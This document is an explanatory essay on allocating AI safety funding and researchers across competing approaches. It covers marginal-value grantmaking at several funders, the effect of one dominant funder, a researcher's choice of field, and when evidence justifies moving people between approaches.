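In 2016, Open Philanthropy came close to following the rule of equal marginal value. It tended to invest in each cause until returns diminished strongly or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Karnofsky described this approach as far from ideal. Since he often couldn't compare causes directly, he used rough tests, such as whether a grant would substantially strengthen the community working on a problem.

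### Funders who write down their marginal values

Some funders ask evaluators for the curves that the 60-researcher example assumes. In one Survival and Flourishing Fund process (2023), each evaluator draws a curve for every application, showing how much another dollar would be worth at each level of funding. Software then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time giving money to the application where that evaluator values another dollar most. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their curves before the amounts become final.

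The process protects unusual ideas by favouring projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable. If five of six evaluators give a proposal 3 out of 10 and the sixth gives it 10, its average is 4.2, and a funder who ranks by averages would instead choose a dull proposal that everyone scored at 5.

It also makes overestimates more likely. If six evaluators' errors are independent and normally distributed, the most enthusiastic one will on average be 1.27 standard deviations too optimistic. A funder can reduce this error by asking the enthusiast to explain what the other five missed. She should take the high score more seriously if the enthusiast knows the subject and the others don't.

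Lightcone Commons uses the same process but plans a round every three months. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second pays the remaining $50,000. Funders can also give chosen people a budget for grants that can't wait. Habryka expected donors to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Recommendations are due by October 22, 2026, so nobody can yet compare Lightcone Commons' choices with those of a more conventional funder.

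Writing down marginal values makes disagreements visible, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. Each curve also covers only one project, so an evaluator has to notice when two proposals depend on the same assumption and lower the value of the second, just as the value of B fell when it shared A's assumption.

### When one funder is much larger than the rest

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide to the field, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, more than 70% of the total for the funders it lists. Many of the figures are best guesses, some money may be counted twice, and the total includes policy as well as technical research. Still, one organisation's opinion of an approach has a large effect on how many people can work on it.

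Coefficient Giving has been changing how it finds projects. Its hiring post from about May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explains that as staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, they spent more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. This takes more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and they closed an open call to free up time for it.

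The change could increase or reduce variety. Staff can create projects that no applicant would have proposed, such as a company scorecard or a specialised auditor, but an open call brings in ideas that staff would never have looked for. If staff choose the gaps themselves, the portfolio will depend more on their own view of the problem.

One commenter doubted that a shortage of grantmakers could explain unspent money, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund has temporary hires who direct millions of dollars after a month or two. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that creating projects takes far more time and context than responding to applications. He added that an organisation can have room for more money and still not meet his team's bar for a grant. Both of his points seem fair, but smaller funders can still be useful by paying for good work that a large funder has no time to investigate.

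A small funder should therefore first look at what Coefficient Giving already supports. If she copied its split, most of her money would go where the marginal value was already low. Karnofsky advised against worldview diversification for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. The field as a whole can be varied even if each small donor supports only one approach.

### One researcher's choice

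A single researcher shouldn't divide her time the way the field divides its people. If the best split for the field is 40 researchers on A and 20 on B, she shouldn't spend two thirds of her week on A and one third on B, because she would have to keep up with two literatures and might never become good at either approach. She should usually choose one, based on how many people already work on each and where she would be most useful.

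If 55 people work on A and five on B, a researcher who is equally good at both would raise the field's chance of success by 0.12 percentage points by joining A and by 0.48 by joining B. A researcher should therefore choose B unless she would be about four times as productive on A. Once 40 people work on A and 20 on B, joining either adds nearly the same amount, and even a small difference in skill should determine which she chooses.

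She should consider more than which area has the fewest researchers. A brilliant engineer with no talent for proofs may add less as the sixth theorist than as the fifty-sixth person improving a training method. If several people see the same count of researchers and all switch to B, B may also end up with too many people, so she should ask B's mentors who else is about to join.

Where a researcher works also affects which problems she should choose. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore foundational and conceptual ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It especially wants outsiders to do work that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed. A company has some self-interest in this division, since it leaves outsiders less involved in checking the company's own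 models. But the division is a reasonable guide for someone without access to frontier models, who would struggle to compete on experiments that require them.

Her career may suffer if she takes this advice. MATS found that technical organisations mostly want people who can quickly carry out experiments on established agendas. These organisations also rely heavily on references from researchers they know, and fewer people can vouch for someone in an unusual area. MATS thinks training people to set new agendas may be worth more to the field. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected such people to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine work. A funder who wants her to take the less crowded path now could offer a contract long enough to cover the risk to her career.

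### When to move people

In the 60-researcher example, evidence that doubles the odds that an approach would work justifies moving about seven people to it. Suppose a pilot study of B gives a result that is four times as likely if B can work as if it can't. B's chance of working with unlimited people rises from 20% to 50%, and the best number of people on B rises from 20 to 34. If the result is instead four times as likely when B can't work, the best number falls to about six.

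These numbers apply to a field that is just starting. After several years the easiest work is done, so a funder has to estimate how much another year of work on each approach would add. The numbers still show roughly how many researchers strong evidence can justify moving. A demonstration that barely changes the odds justifies moving one person at most.

Several kinds of observation should lead to moves:

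- A test of a shared assumption fails.
- A new tool finds planted faults that all the existing tools miss.
- Independent teams on one approach keep producing the same result.
- The likely deadline moves, or an approach falls far behind the dates its own researchers set.
- A mentor leaves, or another funder starts paying for the same work.

A rise in the number of papers is weaker evidence that an approach works, and popularity is weaker still. If fifty people join an approach because others have joined it, the odds that it works haven't changed, and the next person to join adds less value.

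Moving also takes time. Someone with three years left before the deadline who needs six months to learn a new approach will have only two and a half years of useful work there, so the new approach must offer at least 1.2 times the marginal value of the old one. With one year left, it must offer at least twice as much. As the deadline gets closer, small differences in marginal value no longer justify a move, and the funder should rely more on placing new people well.

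Reviewing the split on a fixed schedule helps because neither the people working on an approach nor its funder is likely to raise the question at the right time. The head of a group rarely volunteers that her researchers would be more useful elsewhere, and a striking result can cause a rush to reassign people that looks foolish a few months later. If everyone knows the review is annual, and the funder has written down in advance which results would change the split, people can work without worrying that each piece of news threatens their jobs.

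Funders can move money more often than teams can move researchers. Lightcone Commons lets its funders change their priorities every three months, which is reasonable for new grants but would probably be too frequent for researchers. Some of the organisations MATS interviewed found three months too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently, and a new approach is at least as hard to judge as a new researcher. An annual review would suit most teams better, with earlier changes only if something as serious as the failure of a shared assumption occurs.

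The review should also consider how hard it would be to restart an approach. If B's chance of being ready in time fell to 10%, the formula would assign it no researchers. But keeping three researchers on it would lower the field's chance of success by only 0.15 percentage points, and if the deadline were later postponed, those three could train the next seventeen.
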